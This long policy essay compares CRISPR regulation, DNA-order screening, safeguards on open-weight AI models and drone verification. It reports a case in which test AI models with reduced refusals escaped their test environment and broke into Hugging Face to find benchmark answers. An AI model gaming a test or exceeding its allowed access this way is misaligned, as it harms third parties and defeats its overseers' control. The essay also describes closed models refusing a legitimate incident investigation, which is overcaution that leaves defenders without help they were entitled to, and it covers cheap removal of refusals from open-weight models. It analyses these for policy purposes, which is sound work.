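CRISPR is a method of changing DNA at a chosen place. A researcher orders a short strand of RNA, called the guide, whose letters match the stretch of DNA to be changed, and puts it into a cell with a protein called Cas9. The protein moves along the DNA until it finds the match, then cuts both strands. The cell repairs the cut, often dropping or adding a few letters, which disables the gene. If the researcher also supplies a template, the cell may copy the template's letters into the DNA.

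In CRISPR gene editing, little changes between jobs except the guide RNA and the DNA template, and laboratories buy the protein from a catalogue. A Japanese company has sold a CRISPR-edited tomato since 2021, and in 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Casgevy, a CRISPR treatment for sickle cell disease. The same steps can weaken a bacterium for a vaccine or make it more dangerous. A ban on CRISPR kits would therefore stop plant breeders and hospitals as well as attackers.

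The good and bad uses of newer gene-editing methods are just as hard to separate. Base editing changes a single letter of DNA without cutting both strands, which reduces repair errors. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia used it to change one letter in the liver cells of a baby with a rare metabolic disease. *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (Irish Times, 2026) describes researchers using the same technique on human embryos.

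Approved therapies change somatic cells, such as those of the blood or liver, and patients do not pass the change on to their children. An edit to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including eggs or sperm, so descendants may inherit it. Editing an embryo that is then used to start a pregnancy is called heritable editing. Here a rule can single out the further step that the harmful use requires, which is starting the pregnancy, because an edited embryo in a dish harms no child.

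### He Jiankui's experiment

In 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. His team edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. People who inherit a broken copy of the gene from each parent resist infection. That November MIT Technology Review found the trial in a public registry, and He Jiankui announced in online videos that twin girls had been born, just before an international summit on genome editing in Hong Kong.

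The medical case for editing the embryos was poor. Fertility clinics can already wash sperm so that the father does not pass on the virus. According to the data presented in Hong Kong, neither twin had the natural protective mutation, and one still had a working copy of the gene.

Chinese guidelines from 2003 already prohibited He Jiankui's experiment. Provincial investigators reported that he had forged ethics papers and sent other people to take blood tests in the volunteers' place, because China bars people with HIV from assisted reproduction. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. According to Scientific American, the court also fined him three million yuan (about $430,000) and revealed that there was a third gene-edited baby.

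Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, explain that prosecutors used a general offence in Article 336 of the criminal law because the guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. China then added an article to the Civil Code, in force from January 2021, that governs research on human genes and embryos. An amendment to the criminal law, in force from that March, made it a specific crime to implant an edited embryo in a person or an animal, with up to seven years in prison in the worst cases. Under ethical guidelines from July 2024, any clinical research on heritable editing counts as irresponsible for now, but the government could consider it later if researchers settle the safety questions and society broadly agrees.

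The old rules did not stop He Jiankui. But his experiment required volunteers, embryologists and a clinic, and it produced children, so investigators had people to question and records to check. The girls' births became public within weeks.

### Why heritable editing has stayed rare

Eight years later, those three children are still the only people known to have been born from edited embryos, even though the editing tools are now far better. Several things could explain this, and their effects are hard to separate.

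Embryo editing does not yet work reliably. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which nearly nine in ten cells showed signs of edits in the wrong place. Prime editing, a newer method, has reduced unintended insertions and deletions in somatic cells to fewer than one per 500 edits. Embryo editing can also cause mosaicism, in which only some cells carry the edit. A clinic can safely remove only a few cells for testing, so a clean result does not prove that the rest of the embryo is sound.

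Zou and colleagues report a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which 70 had clear policies against heritable gene editing and none allowed it. The other 26 had no outright ban, but no clinic in any of them has announced a birth from an edited embryo. In the United States, nobody can lawfully start a pregnancy with an edited embryo without the FDA's permission, and a rider of about 100 words, which Congress has attached to spending bills every year for about a decade, prevents the FDA from considering any trial that involves one.

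Professional norms fill some of the gaps in the law. In 2019 Emmanuelle Charpentier and Feng Zhang, two of the scientists who developed CRISPR, joined others in calling for a moratorium on heritable editing. *The Ethics of Human Embryo Editing via CRISPR-Cas9 Technology*, a review of the ethical arguments, reports that an advisory committee to the World Health Organization judged it irresponsible for anyone to go ahead but stopped short of recommending a moratorium. The Broad Institute bans human germline use in its licences for base and prime editing, and a company that broke the ban could lose its right to the technology. Other norms are loosening. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research moved heritable editing from its "prohibited" category to "currently not permitted".

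Embryo editing takes place during in vitro fertilisation (IVF), so it needs a doctor to collect eggs, a laboratory to grow the embryos, and a woman willing to carry one. Health authorities generally license and inspect fertility clinics, and a clinic that loses its licence loses its ordinary patients too.

Demand is also weak, because most couples at risk have an easier option. If both parents carry one faulty copy of a gene and the disease takes two, each embryo has a one in four chance of being affected. The chance that all of *n* embryos are affected is:

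(1/4)ⁿ

With four embryos, the chance that all of them inherit the disease is 1 in 256. The parents can test them and choose a healthy one without editing. Editing offers an advantage over testing only when every embryo must inherit the disease, for instance when both parents have two faulty copies. A 2019 analysis of 19 single-gene disorders estimated that fewer than a dozen such births occur in the United States each year. A report by American and British academies estimated that up to 200 couples in India were certain to pass on the blood disorder beta thalassaemia, as were potentially thousands in sub-Saharan Africa with sickle cell disease.

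Weak demand and poor reliability probably explain why nobody has set up in a country without a ban. The law and the licences better explain why established clinics and large companies keep away, since they have the most to lose. Weak demand and poor reliability may be the less lasting obstacles. Reliability is improving, and demand could grow because, as KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality* points out, patients saved by gene therapy can still pass the mutation to their children. Demand could grow much more if parents wanted taller or cleverer children, though experts doubt that editing could deliver cleverer ones, because intelligence depends on a great many genes and on upbringing.

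The ban also needs only moderate compliance. Each violation may seriously harm one child and that child's descendants, but the harm does not spread through a population in months as a germ can. A rule that stops nearly everybody therefore achieves most of its purpose, even if another He Jiankui evades it.

### Companies and calls for a moratorium

The ban now applies to companies with investors. In 2025 reporters identified three American startups interested in editing embryos: Manhattan Genomics, Preventive and Bootstrap Bio. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026, and its co-founder Cathy Tie started Origin Genomics, which says it will work only in the United States and under an independent ethics board. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reported that by September the company was testing its method on cells in New York. The rider allows it to do laboratory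 research with private money but not to start a pregnancy.

Others have explored working abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, whose investors include Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, was considering experiments in the United Arab Emirates. According to KQED, Preventive's founder told reporters that the company will not bring a baby to term until research shows the method is safe. Bootstrap Bio's co-founder has talked of testing gene editing on adults in Próspera, a lightly regulated economic zone in Honduras.

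Max Berry, co-founder of another company, Nucleostream, told a meeting in Berkeley in 2025 that a well-funded team could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. That year, three gene-therapy organisations called for a ten-year international moratorium and estimated that fully understanding the risks would take much more than a decade. Both estimates may be right, because implanting an embryo takes much less time than learning how the edits affect the resulting person and that person's children.

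Supporters of a moratorium argue that nobody can consent on behalf of descendants, and that an edit would be hard to remove once it had spread through a population. Ben Hurlbut of Arizona State University worries that parents who dislike editing would feel pushed into it because others were doing it. But *Germline genome editing of human IVF embryos*, an article by a medical ethicist, argues that unduly strict conditions would stifle a young science with great potential benefits. The argument is strongest for couples whose embryos would all inherit a serious disease, but there are few such couples, so it is a weak reason to hurry.

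A move abroad would weaken the ban, but the ban would still have some effect. A clinic in Próspera would need patients, most of whom would come home with the child, and governments could punish their own citizens for using the clinic or investing in it. Such penalties would work less well if a large country legalised the procedure. Zou and colleagues note that South Africa's 2024 guidelines are more encouraging than other countries'.

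### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Regulating clinics does not help against someone who wants to make a pathogen more dangerous, because that work can be done in any suitable laboratory. To address this risk, governments and companies have concentrated on the supply of made-to-order DNA. Companies build strands from a sequence the customer sends, and biologists routinely order them for vaccines, diagnostics and basic research. In 2006 an American advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the government focus on this step, where a sequence on a computer becomes physical material. The same year, The Guardian reported buying a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not properly checked who was ordering it.

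To screen an order, a company uses a program to compare it with known sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins, and checks who the customer is. If the program flags the order, an employee asks what it is for and whether the customer is entitled to have it, then fills, refuses or reports it. Britain's guidance also asks customers to declare sequences from dangerous microbes and toxins themselves, and asks companies to have customers update their details every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*.

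Companies began doing this in the late 2000s without any law requiring it, and several formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium to agree on common standards. Governments have been slower. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) surveys the rules abroad, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy the White House issued on 5 November 2026.

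| Place | Rule on screening, December 2026 | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| United States, buyers with federal life-science funding | Must buy DNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers that screen | Yes, in stages until October 2027 |
| United States, everyone else | Two bipartisan bills in Congress | No |
| European Union | Proposed law covering all sellers, with fines of up to 5 percent of worldwide revenue | Not yet; adoption expected in 2027 |
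| United Kingdom | Government guidance since 2024 | No |
| New Zealand | Bill that would require screening | No; the bill has stalled |
| China | No national rule, though large firms such as BGI follow the consortium's standards | No |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology will now test the screening programs and the suppliers, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. Flagged orders will go directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university.

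Private buyers are the main gap in screening. An estimated quarter of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening and can undercut those that do. This helps explain why major American synthesis companies, unusually, want a law covering the whole market. Mehta and Hopkins warn that large firms may also like such a law because they can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones.

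American customers buy roughly 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, so foreign suppliers have a strong reason to meet American screening standards. But a supplier can still screen only its American orders.

Tests of screening have given mixed but improving results. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, examined four screening programs that their makers had recently updated to recognise dangerous AI-altered sequences. He found that two detected these sequences reliably as they stood and that upgraded versions of the other two did better. He still concluded that the field urgently needs other approaches, because AI design tools keep improving. A laboratory test also cannot show how many companies use these programs, or what their staff do when an alarm goes off.

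Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, has set goals for 2030. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, want more than 80 percent of providers to screen orders and customers, and 90 percent to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80 percent screened and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order. The chance that such an order would get past a company picked at random is:

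1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28

If companies only refused bad orders, a buyer could keep trying, and the chance of getting the DNA from at least one of five companies would be 1 − 0.72⁵, or 81 percent. If the first company to refuse called the police, the chance would stay near 28 percent. Reporting bad orders therefore matters about as much as detecting them, and so does keeping secret which companies are lax, another of Sentinel Bio's goals. Even 28 percent would be far too high if every success led to an epidemic, but turning the DNA into a working germ takes skill, and many buyers would fail.

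Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University says in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on the new policy, that screening is one tool among several. Biologists have many ways to alter DNA without having it made from scratch, including CRISPR. She wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help whether an epidemic began in a laboratory or in nature.

When a tool cannot be split into safe and dangerous versions, governments can still regulate uses that need visible premises, or suppliers of things users cannot easily make. They have left CRISPR on sale and focused on fertility clinics and DNA suppliers. This works only while people need the clinic or the supplier. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, are already reducing the need for a supplier. American policy requires new machines sold to federally funded laboratories to refuse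 any job that a verified screening program has not authorised. The many machines already in use have no such lock, and the policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy them back.

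## Whether dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones in open weights

Governments can leave gene-editing kits on sale because anyone planning to misuse one usually also needs a clinic or a DNA supplier, which governments can regulate. Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its abilities in one file and can use them on a private machine, so the developer would have to remove the dangerous ones before release. Researchers worry most about hacking and biological weapons, and separating dangerous abilities from useful ones looks more feasible for biological weapons than for hacking.

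### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an AI agent broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the model hub. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset that ran code when the company's systems processed it, then collected login credentials and moved on to several internal systems. The company's monitoring software, which uses language models to pick out real alarms, raised the alert. Because the log held more than 17,000 events, staff used AI agents of their own to work out what the intruder had done.

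Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyze the hack with closed models, which Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. These models refused a large part of the work because it involved sending them many real attack commands, and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, Zhipu's open-weight model, and ran it on their own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days, without sending any of the stolen credentials outside the company.

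OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on a hacking benchmark, with their refusals deliberately reduced. The models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers.

A model can be very useful to defenders before it is equally useful to attackers. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 did much worse at building attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* notes that GLM-5.2, like Kimi K3, never gained full control of a target in the British and American test on 41 browser flaws. The overlap between defensive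 and offensive abilities is still large. Investigators have to understand attack commands to reconstruct an attack, which is much of what it takes to write them, and defenders also build attacks to find out which flaws they must fix first.

Hugging Face wrote that the episode was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, but it advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an incident. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, to which security teams can apply. A company that hosts its own model can thus give an ability to some customers and withhold it from others. A developer that publishes weights cannot do this because it does not know who the users are.

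### Hacking and ordinary programming

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) includes scores for both hacking and ordinary programming, so the two can be compared. (Z.ai is Zhipu's newer name.) In PortBench, a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. In ExploitBench, it tries to build the most powerful attack it can from a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CTF Archive contains 285 hacking puzzles. CAISI turned off the closed models' service-level safeguards for these tests. The scores are percentages.

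| Model | PortBench (programming) | ExploitBench (attacks) | CTF Archive (puzzles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 42 | 21 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 38 | 48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 41 | 71 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80 | 57 | 66 |

The four models rank in the same order on programming and on building attacks, and in nearly the same order on the puzzles. This is weak evidence that the skills are linked, since the sample is small and a richer developer may spend more on everything. The way models hack also suggests a link. The security firm Irregular tested K3 on its own machines, and its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model stood out for adapting published attack techniques, building its own tools, diagnosing failures and checking each stage before starting the next. Programmers do all of these things every day, apart from adapting attack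 techniques.

K3 was a partial exception. It was about level with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in general ability, but it scored only 32 percent on ExploitBench in tests by UK AISI and CAISI, where GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. On the simulated company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. A developer can evidently build a model that is strong at programming but mediocre at hacking, at least for a while.

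Moonshot then tried to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones by cutting material about cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training, to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do. This lowered the model's score on Moonshot's own exploit test from 90.5 to 81 percent. Constantin reports that K3 had scored 33.3 percent on the same test and that DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model, scored 85.7 percent.

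The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of the uncut version's gain over K3 (9.5 of 57.2 points). They achieved Moonshot's modest goal, since the released model scored slightly below an open model that people could already use. The released model was still much better at hacking than K3.

The result does not show how well a more thorough cut would work. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro by training K3 further, so its cuts presumably left intact what K3 had already learned. They also covered only part of what the new training taught. Moonshot describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", much of it in coding, and coding practice can improve a model's hacking ability even without any text about attacks.

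Zhipu set out to improve GLM-5.2's coding and its work as an agent. In Zhipu's own tests, the resulting model, GLM-5.3, also got the best score of any model on CyberGym, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Zhipu then delayed releasing the weights for safety testing, but a delay does not separate the dangerous abilities from the useful ones.

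### Tests of biological ability

Biology tests of open models are scarcer and harder to interpret. OpenAI ran one of the most ambitious before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Its researchers assumed that somebody would retrain the model to do harm, so they retrained it themselves, as *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes. They trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at biology tasks relevant to creating a threat, and another to solve hacking puzzles. Both fell short of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields.

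Zhang (2026) reports in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on a biology test of tacit knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI judged that releasing the weights might add slightly to what open models could already do in biology but would not substantially advance it, and published them.

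The tests were unusual because the testers acted as attackers instead of testing the model as released. Their weakness is that the comparison models have since had several successors, and closed models have improved quickly at the same kind of problem. Anthropic reports that within a year its Claude models went from scoring below world-class experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments.

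Official tests of later open models provide less evidence about biology. The British and American evaluation of K3 covered only hacking. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biology questions, and it answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. But CAISI scored only whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were right, so the results measure GLM-5.2's safeguards and don't show how much the model could help someone make a pathogen.

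Even tests of accuracy may not settle that. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that questions a computer can mark automatically made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Scores on these questions are easy to compare across models, but a good score does not prove that a novice using the model could carry out the experiment. According to Zhang, the machine learning professor David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

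### Refusal training

The most common way to try to separate dangerous abilities from useful ones is to train a model to refuse harmful requests. This changes when the model uses an ability but leaves the ability in the weights. It also depends on the model recognising harm from the request. CAISI sent 30 hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose to GLM-5.2, which refused most of them. It never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks but stated no such purpose. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks either. Criminals and security testers ask for the same work, so the model can judge a user's purpose only from what the user reveals.

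People have repeatedly removed refusals from open-weight models at little cost. In 2023 the researcher Simon Lermen and two colleagues removed most refusals from the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also cites research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it for something else, and standard tests often missed the change.

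AISI found that its evaluations of recent open models were "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got round the refusals. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 only with its refusals intact, and presents the results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

Refusals still stop people who would not look for a modified version, and they keep working when a hosting service offers the original model. They do little to stop determined misusers, so they help much more against fraud than against biological weapons.

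### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning something dangerous. Before training, a program removes documents on the hazardous subject from the text. Anyone who later wants the model to have that knowledge has to teach it, because the model never learned it and so there is nothing to unlock.

The best evidence that filtering training data works comes from *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 study by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same text. Their filter searched for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to classify the flagged documents. The filtered models showed far less knowledge of biological threats and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also remained substantially resistant to learning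 about biological threats when the team trained them further on up to 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

Casper and colleagues, whose authors include O'Brien, report that the filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used in training. It also threw out many harmless documents. Suppose that one document in a thousand is hazardous, and that a filter catches 95 percent of the hazardous ones but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The harmless share of what it removes is:

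(0.02 × 0.999) ÷ (0.02 × 0.999 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 95 percent

Filtering removes only about 2 percent of the model's training text, which hardly matters overall. But the documents removed by mistake are probably those most similar to the hazardous ones, so a vaccine researcher would notice the loss much more than an accountant would.

OpenAI, however, found one form of training data filtering ineffective for gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues think the results may differ because of details of the method, which are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much data they removed. They conclude that filtering works better for an entire field of science or engineering than for a niche topic or a tendency such as toxic language. They leave open whether it can limit offensive hacking, which is hard to separate from defence.

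O'Brien's team found that filtering also doesn't stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. A user who already has the right scientific papers can paste them in, and a model with web access can look for them.

### Unlearning and tamper resistance

Filtering requires a developer to plan ahead and perhaps to retrain the model if the filter fails. Unlearning would take less work. The developer trains the finished model a little further so that it gives useless answers on a hazardous subject while its other answers stay the same. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025), Zora Che and colleagues reversed the effects of the best unlearning methods they tested within 16 steps of fine-tuning, each step being one round of adjustments to the weights. Relearning a subject from nothing would take far longer, so the knowledge must still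 have been in the weights.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make it harder to undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues simulated attackers' fine-tuning during training and adjusted the model so that these attacks failed. Later that year Xiangyu Qi and others showed that modest changes to the attack could defeat this defence and a similar one. The original tests had covered only the attacks the developers thought of, and attackers can try others.

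Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard, so the practical goal is to make it expensive. The formula for the cost of training shows where the expense would lie. Training one of the *Deep Ignorance* models on 300 million tokens takes:

6 × 6.9 billion weights × 300 million tokens ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

A chip that sustained 300 trillion operations a second would finish the training in about half a day, at a price most people could afford. Collecting 300 million tokens of relevant text, equivalent to more than 2,000 books, is much harder, and someone who could do it would probably already know a great deal about pathogens.

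That barrier may be lower for a larger model. The models in *Deep Ignorance* have about one four-hundredth as many weights as K3, and larger models tend to learn more from each example. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need more extensive filtering. If a leading model could learn the missing subject from 20 books, filtering would offer much less protection.

### Withholding knowledge and withholding skill

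These methods work differently in biology and in hacking because the two depend on different mixtures of knowledge and skill. Some facts about a pathogen, such as the effect of a particular mutation, are hard to predict without an experiment, and a model that has never seen the result can't simply reason its way to it. To break into a program, by contrast, a model mostly needs to read code, notice a mistake and write code that exploits it. The facts it needs are largely in the program, which the attacker can supply. A model trained without any documents about attacks would still have these skills.

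The commercial cost of filtering also differs by field, since a company can sell a model that knows little virology to nearly all of its customers but can't sell a coding model that cannot find bugs. A field suitable for filtering has to be large enough that the model cannot fill the gap from neighbouring subjects, and small enough that few users miss it. Pathogen biology may meet both conditions, but programming clearly doesn't.

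Even in biology, dangerous abilities cannot be cleanly separated from useful ones. A model can learn much of the skill of troubleshooting failed experiments from harmless molecular biology, and gpt-oss-120b came close to OpenAI's best closed model on this kind of ability. Filtering training data is therefore probably better at keeping a model from supplying rare facts than at keeping it from coaching someone who already has them. An attacker would still need to obtain DNA or a live pathogen, so screening DNA orders remains useful regardless of the model's abilities.

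Hacking therefore belongs in the most entangled grade, where one ability serves both good and bad ends. Researchers disagree more about the implications of this than about the classification itself. Supporters of open release think defenders gain more. After the July intrusion Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Sceptics answer that an attacker needs only one success while a defender has to guard every route, and that defenders cannot yet trust AI tools enough to use them in the systems most at risk. Zhang cites an early poll of experts that suggested the balance may favour attackers, at least in the short term.

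The Hugging Face case supports Delangue, but Hugging Face is not a typical victim, because it has many AI engineers and the hardware to run GLM-5.2. A model that can analyse a break-in does little for a small hospital that cannot install its updates on time. The sceptics have the better argument as long as attackers can use a new model faster than ordinary organisations can repair their software. That could change if AI tools made repairs much quicker.

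In biology, the most serious disagreement is over whether filtering will still work on the strongest models. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that a developer can build a lasting gap into a model's knowledge, but OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss suggests that the gap may close. The question will probably stay open until somebody trains a leading model with and without filtering and lets outsiders attack both versions. For now, biology falls between the middle grade and the most entangled one. A developer can probably withhold some dangerous knowledge by acting before the original training, but cannot reliably remove it afterwards. Filtering also can't change the unfiltered models that people have already downloaded, so it can only limit how much more dangerous the next ones are.

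## Verification: what inspectors can see of drones and of open-weight models

A government that required developers to filter dangerous material out of their training data would still have to find out whether they had done so. That is verification, the next of the four criteria, and three quantities describe how well a method of inspection does it:

- Detection rate: the chance that a violation comes to light.
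- False-alarm rate: the share of law-abiding people or firms that inspectors wrongly flag.
- Intrusion: what inspectors learn or disturb beyond the violation itself, such as trade secrets, private messages or the inside of a home.

Improving one of these often worsens another. Suppose that inspectors look for secret AI training by measuring how much electricity 10,000 data centres use, and that five of them are breaking the rule. If the method catches 90 percent of violators and wrongly flags 2 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 200 innocent data centres and four or five guilty ones, and the inspectors will have to go inside to tell them apart.

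### The trade-off between transparency and security

On-site inspections can reveal too much. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which may secretly build a weapon while the other watches for it. For a deal to work, monitoring must make cheating so likely to be detected that it isn't worth trying. It must also not reveal so much that the monitoring state would gain more by attacking, or by building up its own arms, than by keeping the deal. Sometimes no level of access meets both conditions, and the states go on arming even though a deal would leave both better off.

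The speed of cheating matters a great deal. In the model, the cheating state has a chance λ of completing its weapon in each period. If it doesn't, the other state has a chance τ of catching it. The chance that it completes the weapon before anyone catches it is therefore:

λ ÷ (λ + τ(1 − λ))

If monitors have a 50 percent chance each month of catching an unfinished project, a project with a 5 percent monthly chance of success succeeds before being caught about 10 percent of the time. A project with a 50 percent monthly chance does so 67 percent of the time. Rules that can be broken quickly therefore need closer inspection.

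Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's main recent case. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet obstructed the most intrusive inspections. Saddam Hussein's government feared that the United States would use what inspectors saw to help overthrow it. The inspections therefore never reassured Washington, which invaded in 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it feared Germany. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

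The history fits the theory well, although Coe and Vaynman chose the cases themselves. Their model also assumes that monitors never raise a false alarm, which makes inspection look easier than it is.

They add that the same technology can be easy to monitor at one stage and hard at another. To check a ban on producing nuclear material, inspectors visit a few large plants that work slowly. To check a ban on turning existing material into bombs, they might have to search many military bases for a small, quick activity that looks like ordinary explosives testing. The same trade-off applies within a single country, with companies' trade secrets and citizens' privacy in place of military secrets.

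### Registration and Remote ID for drones

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, generally forbids drone flights above 400 feet. It also requires people to register their drones, except those of 0.55 pounds (250 grams) or less flown only for fun. Nobody can read a registration number off a drone in the air, so in January 2021 the FAA published a rule on Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate".

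Under the FAA's Remote ID rule, a drone broadcasts its identity, position, altitude and speed over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, along with the location of the operator or the take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can pick up the signal. Only the FAA can match the identity to an owner, and it shares names with the police for investigations. The FAA first proposed that drones also report their positions over the internet, but it dropped this after public objections and technical difficulties, so a receiver has to be near the drone.

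Owners can buy a drone with Remote ID built in, attach a broadcasting module to an older one, or fly without it in areas that clubs and schools have asked the FAA to recognise. Manufacturers had to comply by 16 September 2022 and operators by 16 September 2023. The FAA acknowledged that many operators could not meet the deadline and relaxed enforcement until 16 March 2024.

Compliance was still low a year later. In April 2025, half of the 415,095 commercial registrations and 31 percent of the 456,169 recreational ones had Remote ID, according to *Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis* (2025) by ASSURE, a university consortium that works for the FAA. Some of the other owners may have stopped flying or may fly only in the recognised areas. The figures leave out everyone who never registered.

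Receivers are the other limitation. ASSURE found that they have a range of about ten miles or less, and that the United States has no network connecting them. A receiver with a ten-mile range covers at most 314 square miles, so covering the mainland would take roughly 10,000 of them, even without hills or overlaps. Most flights last less than 35 minutes, so the operator may be gone before anyone arrives.

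The GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Drones* (2024) that the state and local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how it could help them. An officer who wanted an owner's name had to ask one of 25 FAA agents, who typically answered within 48 hours. All seven law enforcement agencies the GAO interviewed said this was too slow. The sample was small and not representative, but the delay is unlikely to have been only a local problem, because those 25 agents covered the whole country.

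Access has improved since then. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up registrations directly, according to GAO's record of how agencies have acted on its recommendations. The Justice Department, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part. The Department of Homeland Security had planned to finish an app for the police by August 2025, but GAO still lists that work as incomplete. As of May 2026, the FAA had not yet issued a final rule that it expects to provide live, networked data on drones.

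### Home-built drones and the World Cup

A person who builds a drone from mail-order parts can add a Remote ID module or leave it out, so the signal identifies people who obey the rule. Justice Department officials told GAO that it could still help them find the others, because a drone with no signal stands out among drones that have one. But someone has to spot the drone first, by radar, camera or radio receiver, and the surveillance systems that track airliners generally miss small drones. Radio receivers can also miss drones steered through a thin optical cable, which gives off no radio signal. Both armies in Ukraine fly such drones.

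Officials detect drones much better when they concentrate on a few places. During the 2026 World Cup, the FAA barred drones within three nautical miles of American stadiums on match days and within one nautical mile of fan gatherings, with fines of up to $100,000. FBI teams stationed at the stadiums to detect and disable drones found more than 1,600 in the restricted zones and seized more than 700, according to *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup* (Putman, 2026).

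FAA head Bryan Bedford took the seizures as proof that the government "can actually identify the users", as Shepardson (2026) reported in *US agencies have seized more than 700 drones near World Cup sites*. The seizures show this only for eleven host cities over a few weeks. Nobody knows how many drones the teams missed, and the ones they caught may not have been the most dangerous. Prosecutors charged one man who had been trying to film a church in Houston with an ordinary DJI Mavic 3, according to Skores (2026) in *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*, and someone planning an attack would probably have taken more care.

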